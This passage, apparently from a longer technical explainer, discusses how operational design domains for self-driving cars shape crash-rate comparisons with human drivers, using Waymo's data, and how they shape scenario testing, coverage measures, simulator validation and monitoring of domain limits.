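The situation is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. For example, if two recorded situations contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the new situation is inside, although neither recorded situation would have been enough alone. The researchers choose the threshold by testing it on held-back inside points and limiting how many it may wrongly exclude. If a known outside point scores too high, the procedure narrows the function that contributes most to that score, repeating this until the point is safely outside.

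The resulting boundary can follow relationships between attributes, such as a safe speed that falls as rain increases, without an engineer specifying them. Simpler methods that draw one convex shape around all the data can include situations that do not belong in the domain, and this boundary avoids that fault.

The procedure from Christensen and colleagues merges near-identical records, so a situation that a vehicle has met once affects the boundary as much as one it has met ten thousand times. They keep the visit counts as separate evidence of coverage. This is sensible because resemblance to recorded conditions does not establish that a condition is safe. Somebody must still decide which records belong inside the boundary. The method also assumes continuous measurements, which suits rainfall better than road type. They tested it on synthetic data and an aviation problem, not on driving.

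### The objection that there are too many conditions

In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) raise a more general difficulty: there are too many relevant conditions to list. A domain with only ten attributes and five values for each has 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, which would be about 28 miles per combination if spread evenly. Real driving is concentrated in common conditions, so many combinations would have no miles.

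Each exclusion considerably shortens the list of situations, since leaving out snow also removes snow at night, on hills and in heavy traffic. According to Skoglund and colleagues, developers also often leave out increasingly improbable situations once the chance that an omitted hazard poses an unreasonable risk is low enough.

That cut-off needs care, because a rare condition can still add many crashes. Suppose a fleet crashes once per million miles in most conditions, but 500 times per million miles in a condition that makes up 0.1% of its driving. That condition adds 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 crashes per million miles, which raises the fleet's overall rate by about half. Developers need a rough estimate of both the condition's share of miles and its crash rate before they can ignore it, and they are least likely to have either for a condition nobody thought of.

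Road experience answers part of the objection better. A fleet's crash rate includes crashes in conditions that nobody listed, in proportion to how often the fleet meets them. The company can therefore learn that the total risk is low without identifying every source of it. It loses this assurance when it changes the mix of conditions the fleet drives in, for example by entering a city where one of the unlisted conditions is common.

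### Matching human drivers to the domain

A company that claims to be safer than human drivers has to compare its cars with people driving in similar conditions. Location alone makes a large difference. According to Waymo, drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A national average would overstate the risk in Boston about threefold and understate it in Memphis by the same factor.

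The remedy is to keep the fleet's shares of miles and replace its crash rates with those of human drivers:

human benchmark = sum over conditions of (fleet's share of miles × human crash rate)

Chen and colleagues (2024) developed this adjustment for location in *Dynamic Benchmarks*. The release notes for Waymo's public crash data (Waymo, 2025) describe a map divided into cells of about half a square mile each. Cells where Waymo drives more count more in the benchmark, even if they have little other traffic. Robotaxis drive mostly in dense districts, where their customers are and crashes are more common, so the adjustment raised the human rate for injury crashes from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles in data through July 2024. It raised the rates for crashes with an airbag deployment and for police-reported crashes by 18% and 22%, respectively.

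The adjustment makes Waymo look better, but without it the comparison would be between taxis in city centres and a human average that includes quiet suburbs.

Time of day was harder to match, because researchers had crash records by the hour but no count of the miles people drove in each hour. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, added detailed traffic volumes from the data company Inrix. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. People drive only 1.5% of their miles in those hours, so a daily average obscures the higher risk. Waymo drives about four times that proportion of its miles in the same hours.

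People driving where and when Waymo's cars do would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than this benchmark over 127 million driverless miles, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 88%.

A fleet's crash rate and the rate it is compared with must also count the same thing. A typical collision involves more than one vehicle, so the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's rate counts its crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is, a mistake Waymo warns against in its description of its methods.

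No such method fully matches an ODD, because nobody records how many miles people drive in every condition it contains. Waymo's benchmark does not match fog or rainfall directly, and neither side of the comparison includes much snow, because the cities it covers get little. The benchmark also covers all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. It can show whether the cars drive better than the current mix of drivers, but not whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person.

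### Waymo's comparison through June 2026

Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, developed the comparison in a 2024 paper on 7.1 million driverless miles and a 2025 paper on 56.7 million. In the first, they found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury but 55% fewer police-reported crashes, so the size of the benefit depended on which crashes they counted. Waymo has continued the comparison on a public data page, which by the end of June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas.

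The crash counts come from reports that federal rules require from every company operating an ADS. Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault and counts injuries to anyone involved. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
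|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The bottom row comes from applying the weighted formula to the rows above it, with each area's share of the miles as its weight. San Francisco has 30% of the miles but more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers, so it has an outsized effect on the result. For the other four areas combined, the reduction would be about 73%. If Waymo grows fastest in places where people already drive fairly safely, its headline percentage could fall even if its driving gets no worse.

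The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. The Waymo car was probably in front in most of the front-to-rear crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied federal reports from all companies for 2021 to 2024 and found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

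#### Freeways

The human benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo describes its freeway mileage as "limited" but does not give the freeway share with the results. A small share would barely change the results. Even if 5% of the 271.3 million miles had been on freeways, with no injury crashes there, the injury-crash rate on surface streets would be 0.71 and the reduction would still be 81%.

For the same reason, the result provides almost no evidence about freeways, where the cars could have done very well or very badly without visibly changing the average. The 82% figure therefore has little bearing on freeway construction zones, the problem that led to California's restriction in November 2026.

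#### Uncertainty

Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Allowing for chance variation in a count of that size, the reduction relative to human drivers is roughly 80% to 85%. That range is narrow, but it leaves out uncertainty about the human crash rate.

By a national estimate, US drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human benchmark to correct for this. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Some correction is clearly right, but the true share of unreported crashes may differ between cities, and Waymo acknowledges that it cannot easily calculate an uncertainty interval for it. The reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82%, and the benchmark for those crashes has no such correction.

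Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a crash involving one has fewer people to injure. Jang found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the crashes compared, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human driver. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These percentages measure how often a crash injures someone, not how often crashes happen. Empty cars probably inflate Waymo's injury result somewhat, but they cannot explain most of it, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

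#### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison using federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own result.

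However, the reduction varied widely by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's table, but here it has the smallest of the three cities with larger samples. The two analyses count different crashes, and Waymo has noted elsewhere that California's police data miss many human crashes with only property damage. That would make human drivers there look safer than they are, and may explain part of the difference.

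The study contains no driverless freeway miles, so its result does not cover a large part of ordinary driving. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. IIHS also counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

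### Rare and new conditions

When a company adds a condition to its domain, the first evidence from the road is usually a modest number of miles with no serious crashes. The rule of three gives the highest crash rate reasonably compatible with that record.

Suppose crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of no crashes in n miles is then

P(no crashes) = e^(−λn)

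A high rate makes a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which its probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05
λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996
λ ≈ 3/n

If a fleet has driven a million miles without a crash, we can therefore rule out, at this level of confidence, a crash rate above 3 per million miles, but we can't conclude that the rate is zero.

Waymo's cars had no crashes with a serious injury or death in three areas, so the result for each appears as a 100% reduction.

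| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Upper bound, 3/n (per million miles) | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The evidence is strong in Los Angeles, where even the upper bound is far below the human rate. In Austin it is just below. In Atlanta the bound is above the human rate, and a fleet that drove exactly as well as local people would have had about a 15% chance of the same clean record. (Waymo's published intervals also have a lower limit, which makes them slightly stricter: with no crashes, their upper limit is about 3.7/n.)

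To show a serious-crash rate below the combined human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or about 23 million with only one. Fatal crashes are rarer still, and Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to test for a difference in their rate.

Even a large mileage total provides little evidence about safety in a rare condition. If a condition occurs in 0.1% of Waymo's driving, 271 million miles include only about 271,000 miles of it. With no injury crashes in those miles, the upper bound on the injury crash rate would still be 11 per million miles, about three times the average human rate. If the company never recorded the condition, the relevant miles are also hard to identify.

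Averages over broad categories can hide a weakness in the same way. Jang cites a matched study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which found that crashes of automated vehicles were 5.25 times more frequent than those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, but less likely in most other situations. That study included driver-assistance systems, so it is weak evidence about driverless cars. Scanlon and colleagues found fewer injury crashes in every period they examined, but a period several hours long could still contain a worse half-hour at sunset.

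A company can borrow evidence from similar conditions, which is what insurers do when a customer has little claims history. They combine the customer's own record with the average for a larger group:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × group average

The weight Z ranges from 0 to 1 and grows with experience. Jang applied a version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even in the city with the most data, the estimate depended more on the group's record than on the city's own.

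Borrowing works only if the places are alike in ways that matter to the ADS. Distance is a poor guide to this, since downtown Phoenix may have more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs. Jang tried to learn the similarities from road layouts, population and human crash data, but estimated that it would take about twelve cities to detect the benefit. It is also uncertain whether places that are equally dangerous for human drivers are equally dangerous for an ADS, because some causes of human error, such as drunkenness, don't apply to software, and software may make other errors, such as misreading an unfamiliar sign.

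Waymo uses its release criteria and safety case to decide whether a system is safe enough to release. The crash comparison that produced the 82% figure serves only as a later check. If no driverless car has yet carried a passenger in some condition, the evidence of safety there has to come from tests.

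## How the domain determines what is simulated and tested

Driving on public roads can't supply that evidence before launch. The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles suggest a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as one possible safety target. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains that a manufacturer may derive a more suitable figure for its own ODD. By the rule of three, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to show at 95% confidence that it meets the 10⁻⁷ target. A thousand cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years, and they would have to run the same software throughout.

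Developers therefore turned to scenario-based testing, in which engineers stage chosen situations, mostly in simulation, instead of waiting for them to happen. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2025) dates the change to 2017, a year after Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock showed that proving safety by mileage alone would be impractical. The ODD determines which situations engineers have to stage. The ISO taxonomy lets them link each ODD attribute to test scenarios, but it sets no test procedures, so developers and regulators have had to work out how to turn an ODD into tests.

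### From conditions to behaviours

The EU rules describe one way to derive a list of scenarios from an ODD. The manufacturer starts with everything in the domain that moves or might block the road, including lorries, cyclists, animals, debris and shopping carts. It lists what each can do, and then what the ADS must be able to do in response.

| Event | Responses the ADS needs |
|---|---|
| A vehicle cuts in from the next lane | Yield, slow down, stop, follow it |
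| An oncoming vehicle strays into the lane | Slow down, stop, move within the lane or out of it |
| A cyclist rides in the lane | Yield, follow |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | Yield, slow down, stop |

The length of this table depends on the ODD. A shuttle on a fenced single-lane course needs no response to a cut-in. When a robotaxi company adds toll roads to its ODD, its cars meet the same kinds of vehicles as before, but they must also choose a gate and adjust their speed in the toll area.

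Engineers call these responses behavioural competencies. The AVSC (2021) published a basic set for driverless vehicles, with a method for deriving measurements of each. It regards the set as a starting point for assessment, because a car that can yield, slow down and follow may still do so too late.

United Nations negotiators have drafted a similar approach for a worldwide regulation on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2026) lists their working papers, including one from January 2026 on "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification". The draft regulation lists animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the talks. When the group Sentient Futures proposed that animals should also count as "other road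 users", some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. Their concern was reasonable because everything on such a list creates events, responses and scenarios to test.

The manufacturer next combines objects, events and conditions into scenarios, which the EU rules divide into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. In a nominal scenario, a van might move into the car's lane 30 metres ahead. In a critical one, it might move in 7 metres ahead on a wet road at night. In a failure scenario, one of the car's radars might stop working just as the van moves over. Engineers find these scenarios by searching records of driving and crashes, and by asking experts what could go wrong. If the ADS depends on remote assistance or other systems outside the car, engineers must also test what happens when those systems fail.

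### From one scenario to many runs

Engineers call a description such as "a van cuts in on a wet road at night" a functional scenario. It can't be tested yet because it leaves out the speeds and distances. When engineers give each quantity a range, it becomes a logical scenario, and when they choose one value from each range, it becomes a concrete scenario that a simulator can run.

Suppose the small-town robotaxi service described earlier is testing this cut-in. The rain has stopped but the road is still wet, so the car may drive at up to 70 km/h.

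| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| The car's speed | 45 to 70 km/h |
| How much slower the van is | 5 to 40 km/h |
| Gap when the van crosses the line | 3 to 40 m |
| Time the van takes to change lanes | 2 to 6 s |
| Hardest braking the road allows | 4 to 6 m/s² |

With ten values for each parameter, this one scenario has 10⁵, or 100,000, concrete versions. Many would teach the engineers very little, since the car would either brake gently with room to spare or have no chance of avoiding the crash. The useful runs are near the point where the outcome changes, and a little physics shows roughly where that is. If the van keeps a steady speed, the smallest gap in which the car can avoid it by braking is

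gap = closing speed × reaction delay + closing speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the distance the car loses before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it loses while slowing to the van's speed. With a delay of half a second, the results are:

| Van slower by | Dry road (7 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5.0 m | 6.6 m |
| 40 km/h | 14.4 m | 21.0 m |

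If the van is 20 km/h slower, a gap of 6 metres is therefore enough on the dry road but not on the wet one. Doubling the difference in speed roughly triples the gap the car needs. If the car took 0.3 seconds longer to notice the van in the dark, it would need an extra 1.7 metres at the 20 km/h difference.

Engineers can use values drawn at random from normal traffic for some runs and concentrate others around these limits. The EU rules require the manufacturer to support its ranges with evidence, such as recorded driving or crash studies. For critical scenarios, the ranges should cover all reasonably foreseeable values, even those nobody has recorded yet.

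### Pass criteria

A formula like this can also serve as a pass criterion. UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 lane-keeping systems, uses one with a delay of 0.35 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s². If the van is travelling 20 km/h slower than the car, the car must avoid a collision when the gap is more than 4.5 metres. That deceleration needs reasonable grip, so a test on a more slippery road would need a different figure.

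"No collisions" would be a poor criterion for the whole set of runs. If the van cuts in 3 metres ahead while driving 40 km/h slower than the car, no car can avoid hitting it. Engineers could remove such runs, but then they wouldn't learn how hard the car hits the van, and braking early may reduce the harm from serious injury to minor damage.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, a 2022 paper, describes how Waymo tests its ADS in scenarios where another road user causes a conflict and the ADS has to act urgently. Waymo collects the scenarios from human crashes, its own driving and experts who know the ODD. It runs each one in simulation with the ADS and again with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, a baseline that crash statistics could not provide. It then compares the collisions and the risk of serious injury.

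In a related study of reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's ADS avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The set of crashes was small, so the difference in avoided collisions comes from only a few cases. Because all the crashes were fatal, they are also a hard but unrepresentative test.

Regulators have not agreed on a common criterion for passing a test. The draft UN regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring after launch than on strict pass marks. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that negotiators considered several options for extra guidance on judging how critical a scenario is, but could not agree on any. Two companies could therefore run the same wet-road cut-in test and use different criteria for a pass.

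### Counting combinations

So far the cut-in has taken place in one set of conditions. To find out how much of the ODD a set of tests has exercised, engineers need a measure of coverage, and the simplest is to count combinations of attribute values. Here is an invented domain with six attributes:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | None; light, moderate or heavy rain | 4 |
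| Light | Day, low light, night | 3 |
| Road type | Freeway, distributor road, minor road | 3 |
| Nearest road user | Car or van, lorry, cyclist, pedestrian | 4 |
| Traffic | Light, medium, dense | 3 |
| Lane markings | Clear, worn, missing | 3 |

These give 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations. If the company adds snow as a fifth kind of precipitation, the total becomes 5 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,620, an increase of 324, because snow can occur with every combination of the other five attributes. The company may also have to retest the first 1,296, since software trained to drive in snow may behave differently on dry roads.

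A simulator can run 1,620 combinations quickly, even hundreds of times each, but a test track can't, and a realistic domain has far more than six attributes. Software testers often handle this with pairwise covering, which means choosing a small set of tests in which every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute.

The company needs at least as many tests as there are pairs of values from the two attributes with the most values. In the original domain, these are precipitation and nearest road user, which form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. Each test has one kind of precipitation and one nearest road user, so it covers only one of these pairs, and the company needs at least 16 tests. Adding snow raises the minimum to 5 × 4 = 20. The smallest workable set may be somewhat larger, because the same tests must also cover the pairs formed by the other attributes.

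Adding snow thus appears to require 324 more tests by one method and about four more by the other. The smaller set can still be effective if most faults depend on one or two conditions. For example, at least one test will combine cyclists with heavy rain, which could reveal that the car can't recognise them in that weather.

Pairwise covering doesn't guarantee that a particular set of three conditions will occur together in a test. Suppose the car loses its lane only in heavy rain, at night, where the markings are worn. Those three attributes have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, and 16 tests can include at most 16 of them. Across the whole domain there are 732 possible triples of values. Each test contains 20, so 16 tests cover at most 320 and miss more than half. The company could require every triple instead, but it would need at least 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 tests and could still miss faults that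 depend on four conditions.

Each test also needs specific speeds and gaps. A cut-in at 30 metres would cover the same pairs as one at 7 metres, but only the one at 7 metres would show much about the brakes.

### Weighting by frequency

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that test cases for a system based on machine learning must occur in the same proportions as in the place where people will use it. Such a system will always make some mistakes, the paper argues, so testing should measure how often it makes them. The paper therefore rejects counting combinations of conditions, which gives a clear afternoon and a foggy rush hour equal weight.

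As with crash rates, the mix of test cases changes the result. The paper's example is software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. With Germany's real mix of about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

Engineers can use the real mix to weight coverage too:

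weighted coverage = sum of the shares of driving in the combinations tested

If a robotaxi company has tested 130 of the 1,296 combinations, it has covered 10% of them. But if those 130 account for 92% of its driving, its weighted coverage is 92%. A regulator who sees only the 10% figure could mistake a sensible choice of tests for a careless one, while a regulator who sees only the 92% figure could overlook the 1,166 untested combinations, some of which may be dangerous.

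Estimating how often each combination of conditions occurs is difficult. Engineers can look up how often it rains and how often roads are wet, but they can't multiply the two to find how often both happen at once. Suppose it rains 10% of the time and the road is wet 15% of the time. Multiplying gives 1.5%, but because rain wets the road, the two occur together nearly 10% of the time.

| Condition | If rain and surface were unrelated | If rain always wets the road |
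|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet road | 1.5% | 10% |
| Rain, dry road | 8.5% | 0% |
| No rain, wet road | 13.5% | 5% |
| No rain, dry road | 76.5% | 85% |

In the first column, 8.5% of the tests have rain but a dry road. The cut-in's conditions, a wet road after the rain has stopped, are also almost three times as common there as they actually are. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from a University of Warwick engineering department, similarly says of the UN rules that dependencies exist between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves.

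A Bayesian network can represent such dependencies with tables that give the probability of each value for every combination of the values it depends on. These tables soon become too large to maintain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a method in which engineers supply only the overall frequency of each value and a formula for each dependency, and an algorithm calculates the rest of the network. Engineers can then draw test cases from the network at random, as if they were sampling real trips. The paper's example is an automatic train, whose surroundings are much more orderly than a city street, so it is unclear how well the method would work for robotaxis.

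Random sampling also gives a rule for when to stop testing. If 3,000 representative runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three again, applied to test runs instead of miles. It has the same weakness in rare conditions, because only about three of the 3,000 runs would include a condition that makes up 0.1% of driving.

The paper is right that combinatorial tests can't measure a failure rate by themselves, but it goes too far in treating their results as invalid. A pairwise test set can still expose faults, which are worth fixing however rarely they occur. A developer can test rare and dangerous conditions far more often than they occur, then weight the results by real-world frequencies to estimate the overall failure rate.

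### Recordings, simulation, tracks and roads

A company can test the wet-road cut-in in several ways, and each provides different evidence.

If one of its cars has already met such a cut-in, engineers can replay the recording to a new version of the software. The sensor data are real, including the glare of headlights on wet asphalt and the drops on the camera. But the recording doesn't change in response to what the new software does. If the new software brakes a second earlier than the old one did, the car should be several metres further back, where the camera recorded nothing. The car behind, whose driver had no reason to brake in the recording, may pass straight through the simulated car. Replay is therefore most reliable for checking what the software perceives and what it first decides to do.

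In a synthetic scenario, engineers place the van where they want it and let models of other drivers react to the car. They can change one thing at a time, for example by repeating the cut-in at 6, 7 and 8 metres. Cost hardly limits the number of runs. Waymo (2026) reports that by February 2026 its cars had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles on roads and its software had driven billions in simulation. The simulated miles are only as informative as the driver models. If the simulated van drivers always signal, the runs won't test how the software handles a cut-in without a signal.

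On a closed track, the tyres, brakes and water are real, and a soft dummy can take the place of the van. Each run takes time to set up, so tracks are best used for a small number of demanding tests and for measuring things that are hard to model, such as grip. Waymo uses closed courses to put its cars in situations such as losing traction on ice, as it explains in *Creating an all-weather Driver*.

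Driving on public roads exposes a car to the natural mix of conditions, including ones that nobody thought to test. It is a poor way to find a particular rare event, and a company cannot responsibly stage a dangerous one in traffic, such as a van swerving 7 metres in front of the car.

The UN's draft technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). These work best together. Engineers can turn an unexpected event on the road into a simulated scenario, vary it thousands of times, and run a handful of the hardest versions on the track.

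### Generated scenarios

Writing every synthetic scenario by hand is slow, and recorded data contain few of the events that matter most. Researchers have therefore begun to generate scenarios with AI. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 31 studies and 10 earlier surveys of scenario methods published since 2015, focusing mostly on work from 2023 onwards.

A large language model can turn a sentence such as "a van cuts in on a wet road" into a file that a simulator can run. Other models learn from recorded traffic and produce new movements for a whole street of vehicles, or generate video and lidar data. In reinforcement learning, software controlling another vehicle is rewarded for creating dangerous situations, which can expose weaknesses in the ADS. Without limits on its behaviour, the software may learn to cause crashes by driving in ways no real driver would.

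A generated scenario can also be physically impossible. Zhou and colleagues warn that a language model may describe a cut-in sensibly but give the vehicle a path it could not follow. They also found no standard way to measure the quality of generated scenarios, and poor coverage of scenarios specific to an ODD. The poor coverage matters especially to a robotaxi company, because ten thousand varied cut-ins on dry freeways do little to test a vehicle that operates on wet city streets.

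The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, generates simulated camera and lidar data. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments, and added lidar output through further training. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very large collection of videos, the Waymo model can depict things that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered. Waymo has shown simulations of a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a tropical street under snow.

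Engineers can control the model by changing how the car drives, rearranging the road and the other road users, or describing the time of day and weather in words. For the cut-in, they could start with a recording from a dry afternoon, move the van closer and ask for night and rain. Older methods rebuild a scene from recorded images and fail when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. According to Waymo, its model stays realistic on a completely new route because it can generate what the cameras never recorded. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation, so the company can test scenes from Norway or Death Valley without sending a car there.

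This greatly widens the range of conditions a company can test. But a generated image of rain doesn't lengthen the simulated car's braking distance, so the simulator also needs the right value for tire grip. Simulating a flood also doesn't show that the car handles floods well. Waymo's announcement includes no pass rates for these scenes or measurements of how closely the generated sensor data match real data.

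### Checking the simulator

Passing a simulated test counts as evidence only if the car would probably have passed on a real road. Ciuffo and colleagues divide the assessment of a simulator's credibility into several parts: how the developer manages its models, what the models assume, whether the software works correctly, whether its results match reality, and an overall judgement.

Verification checks that the simulator's software correctly calculates what its designers intended, for example that the braking formula has no programming error. Validation checks that the formula and its values describe a real car. A simulator that gives wet roads the same grip as dry ones can still pass verification.

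Engineers usually validate a simulator by running the same tests on a track and in simulation. Suppose they stage 30 tests on a wet track in which a van cuts in front of the car, record the speeds and positions, and reproduce each test in simulation. They then compare how close the car came to the van. If the simulated gap is on average 0.4 metres too large, the simulator makes the car look safer than it is. If individual runs are wrong by up to a metre in either direction, a test the car passed in simulation with 0.8 metres to spare might have ended in a collision on the track. The engineers could improve the model or accept only simulated passes with a margin of more than a metre.

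They also need to check perception separately. If the simulated rain degrades the sensor data too little, the software might detect the van after 0.5 seconds in simulation but 0.8 seconds on a real wet night. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the gap shrinks by another 1.7 metres during that delay. Running the perception software on real and simulated versions of the same scene would reveal the delay, even though the two videos might look equally realistic to a person.

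A simulator therefore has something like an ODD of its own. Thirty good matches on a wet track support its results for wet roads at similar speeds, but not for ice. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on how authorities should choose their own confirmatory tests under the UN rules, calls for virtual tests to stay within the simulator's scope and capability. This is a problem for rare conditions, where engineers most want simulation but have the least real data to check it against. A company can check simulated rain against data from thousands of real wet nights, but it would struggle to collect comparable data on tornadoes.

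### Conditions that nobody listed

Even with a perfect simulator, test coverage depends on which attributes are listed for the domain. Critics object that covering the whole list reveals nothing about conditions missing from it.

The six attributes in the earlier example, for instance, include precipitation but not the state of the road surface. A company could test all 1,296 combinations, using dry roads whenever there was no rain, and report 100% coverage. It would still not have tested the cut-in described in this section, which happened on a road that was wet after the rain had stopped.

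Suppose the engineers notice this and add road surface as a seventh attribute, with the values dry, wet and standing water. The total rises to 3,888. Removing the 972 combinations in which rain falls on a dry road leaves 2,916. If the earlier rain tests all used wet roads without standing water, the company has still tested 1,296 of these, so its coverage falls from 100% to 44%.

Other gaps arise because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour, as WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) notes. Two cities can have identical ODD attributes even if drivers in one cut in far more closely. Tests that cover the shared ODD would miss this difference unless engineers also based the tests' parameter ranges on local traffic.

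The objection is correct about coverage as a number, but it is weaker against a whole testing programme, because a fleet on public roads meets unlisted conditions too. Engineers can even estimate how often it will meet a new one. By a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

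Suppose a fleet has made a million trips and its engineers have recorded 40 kinds of unusual condition exactly once each. The chance that the next trip includes a new kind is about 1 in 25,000. At 50,000 trips a day, the engineers should expect about two new kinds every day. Most would probably be harmless, such as an unfamiliar costume, but the estimate shows that the engineers' list of unusual conditions is still incomplete.

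The method works only if someone notices that a condition is new. A car that drives through standing water without trouble may leave no record that the water was there. The estimate also applies only to the places and seasons in which the fleet has driven.

When engineers find a gap, they can add the missing attribute or widen a range, generate new scenarios, and keep them for testing every later version of the software. Other companies would benefit from the same tests. According to the University of York's *Defining operating scenarios*, Germany's PEGASUS project established a common format for sharing scenarios, and the self-driving company Voyage published a set of its own. A UN task force on exchanging information about scenarios is due to hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

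## How a vehicle detects the edge of its domain and responds

On a public road, a self-driving vehicle has to detect conditions such as heavy rain and respond before they exceed what it can handle. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that it has designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD. It also requires the company to describe how the ADS reacts when it is outside the ODD. Both requirements make sense because a company can keep its cars off excluded roads, but fog can still form on a permitted road.

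### The monitoring loop

As the vehicle drives, its software repeatedly estimates the value of each attribute, compares it with the ODD, predicts whether the vehicle is about to leave the ODD, and chooses a response.

A car can easily determine its speed, the time and, from a map, the road type. Weather is harder because a weather feed may report rain for a whole town when only a few streets are getting wet, and the car's sensors measure the rain around the car but not at the next junction. Reports from other cars in the fleet can fill that gap. If there is no reading for one of the domain's conditions, the cautious rule is to assume that the car does not meet it.

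Estimates also contain errors. The small-town robotaxi service described earlier requires visibility of at least 200 metres. If its software can overestimate visibility by up to 20%, visibility may be only 200 metres when the reading is 240, so the car should respond once the reading falls to 240. It should resume normal driving only when the reading is clearly higher, perhaps 300 metres, so that it doesn't stop and start as the fog drifts.

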